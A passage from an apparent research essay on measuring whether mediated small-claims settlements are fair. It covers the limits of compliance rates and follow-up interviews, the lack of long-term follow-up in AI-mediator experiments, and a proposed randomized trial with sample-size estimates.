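Compliance also measures only what the paying side does. A claimant who accepts too little has nothing left to do, so she can't show her dissatisfaction by failing to comply. Worse, her low settlement makes compliance more likely, since defendants in both Maine and Boston paid in full more often when they owed less. If a mediator persuaded claimants to accept 40 cents on the dollar instead of 70, as could happen to the minority claimants in Albuquerque, the compliance rate would probably rise.

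Payment also depends on ability to pay. In Maine, 91 per cent of large businesses, professionals and government agencies paid in full, but only 49 per cent of individuals did. A mediator who mostly handled claims against companies would therefore have an excellent payment record even if the terms were unfair, while a defendant who agreed to a fair sum and then lost her job may never pay it.

Counting returns to court has a similar weakness, because a case returns only if someone files the papers. A plaintiff who has already lost two days' wages over a $400 debt may give up, and the court record will look the same as if the defendant had paid.

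Interviews could identify such cases, but researchers can't reach everyone. Charkoudian and colleagues tried to contact 402 people after about three months and reached 166, or 41 per cent. If 80 per cent of those reached were satisfied, the figure for all 402 could be anywhere from 33 per cent (if none of the missing people were satisfied) to 92 per cent (if all were). The missing people are unlikely to be typical. In Maine, defendants whose opinion of the outcome was unknown had the worst payment record. Only half of those with agreed settlements paid in full, and only 28 per cent of those under a judge's order did.

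### Following people after AI mediation

The main experiments with AI mediators stopped too early to collect any of these measures, so they can't show whether ratings of an AI-drafted compromise predict what happens later. The Habermas Machine's developers reported how people rated statements and how their positions shifted during the process, but not what they thought months afterwards. The students who prepared with an AI mediator for a roommate dispute never negotiated, and Anthropic surveyed the traders in Project Deal before they exchanged their goods. A smaller trial may have followed its participants for weeks or months.

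Long-term follow-up is rare in studies of human mediators too. Department of Justice Canada's meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes*, included 15 studies that measured satisfaction with the outcome, but only one that measured long-term satisfaction. *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001), however, followed families randomly assigned to mediate or litigate. Twelve years later, among parents who lived apart from their children, those who had mediated were more involved in their children's lives than those who had litigated.

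A small-claims court could run a useful study of an AI mediator in about two years. It would randomly assign willing parties to the AI or to a human mediator. A judge would review every settlement, and anyone who refused could go to trial. Before the session, each party would privately state what they thought was owed and what they expected to get. To provide a benchmark, a retired judge would read the file, without seeing the settlement or the ratings, and estimate what a court would award.

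At the end of the session, the parties would answer separate questions about how satisfied they were, how fair the procedure was, how fair the terms were to each side, and whether they had felt free to refuse. Defendants would pay through a court account, so the researchers would know who had paid without having to locate the parties. The researchers would interview the parties after three months and check for enforcement actions after a year.

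The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 80 per cent of defendants who rate a settlement highly pay in full, compared with 70 per cent of those who rate it low. The researchers would need about 290 defendants in each group, or 580 settlements, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If 65 per cent of sessions end in agreement, as in Maine, getting that many settlements would take about 900 sessions. If the researchers relied on interviews and reached only 41 per cent of people, they would need nearly 2,200 sessions. They would also need more if few people gave low ratings, which is likely.

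The most informative comparison would be among highly rated settlements, between those close to the judge's estimate and those far from it. If defendants paid equally often in both groups, compliance would be weak evidence about the terms. At the three-month interview, the researchers could show each party the estimate and ask for a new rating. A claimant who was happy to settle for $300 might then learn that a court would probably have awarded her $800, so the court should decide in advance whether she could reopen the case.
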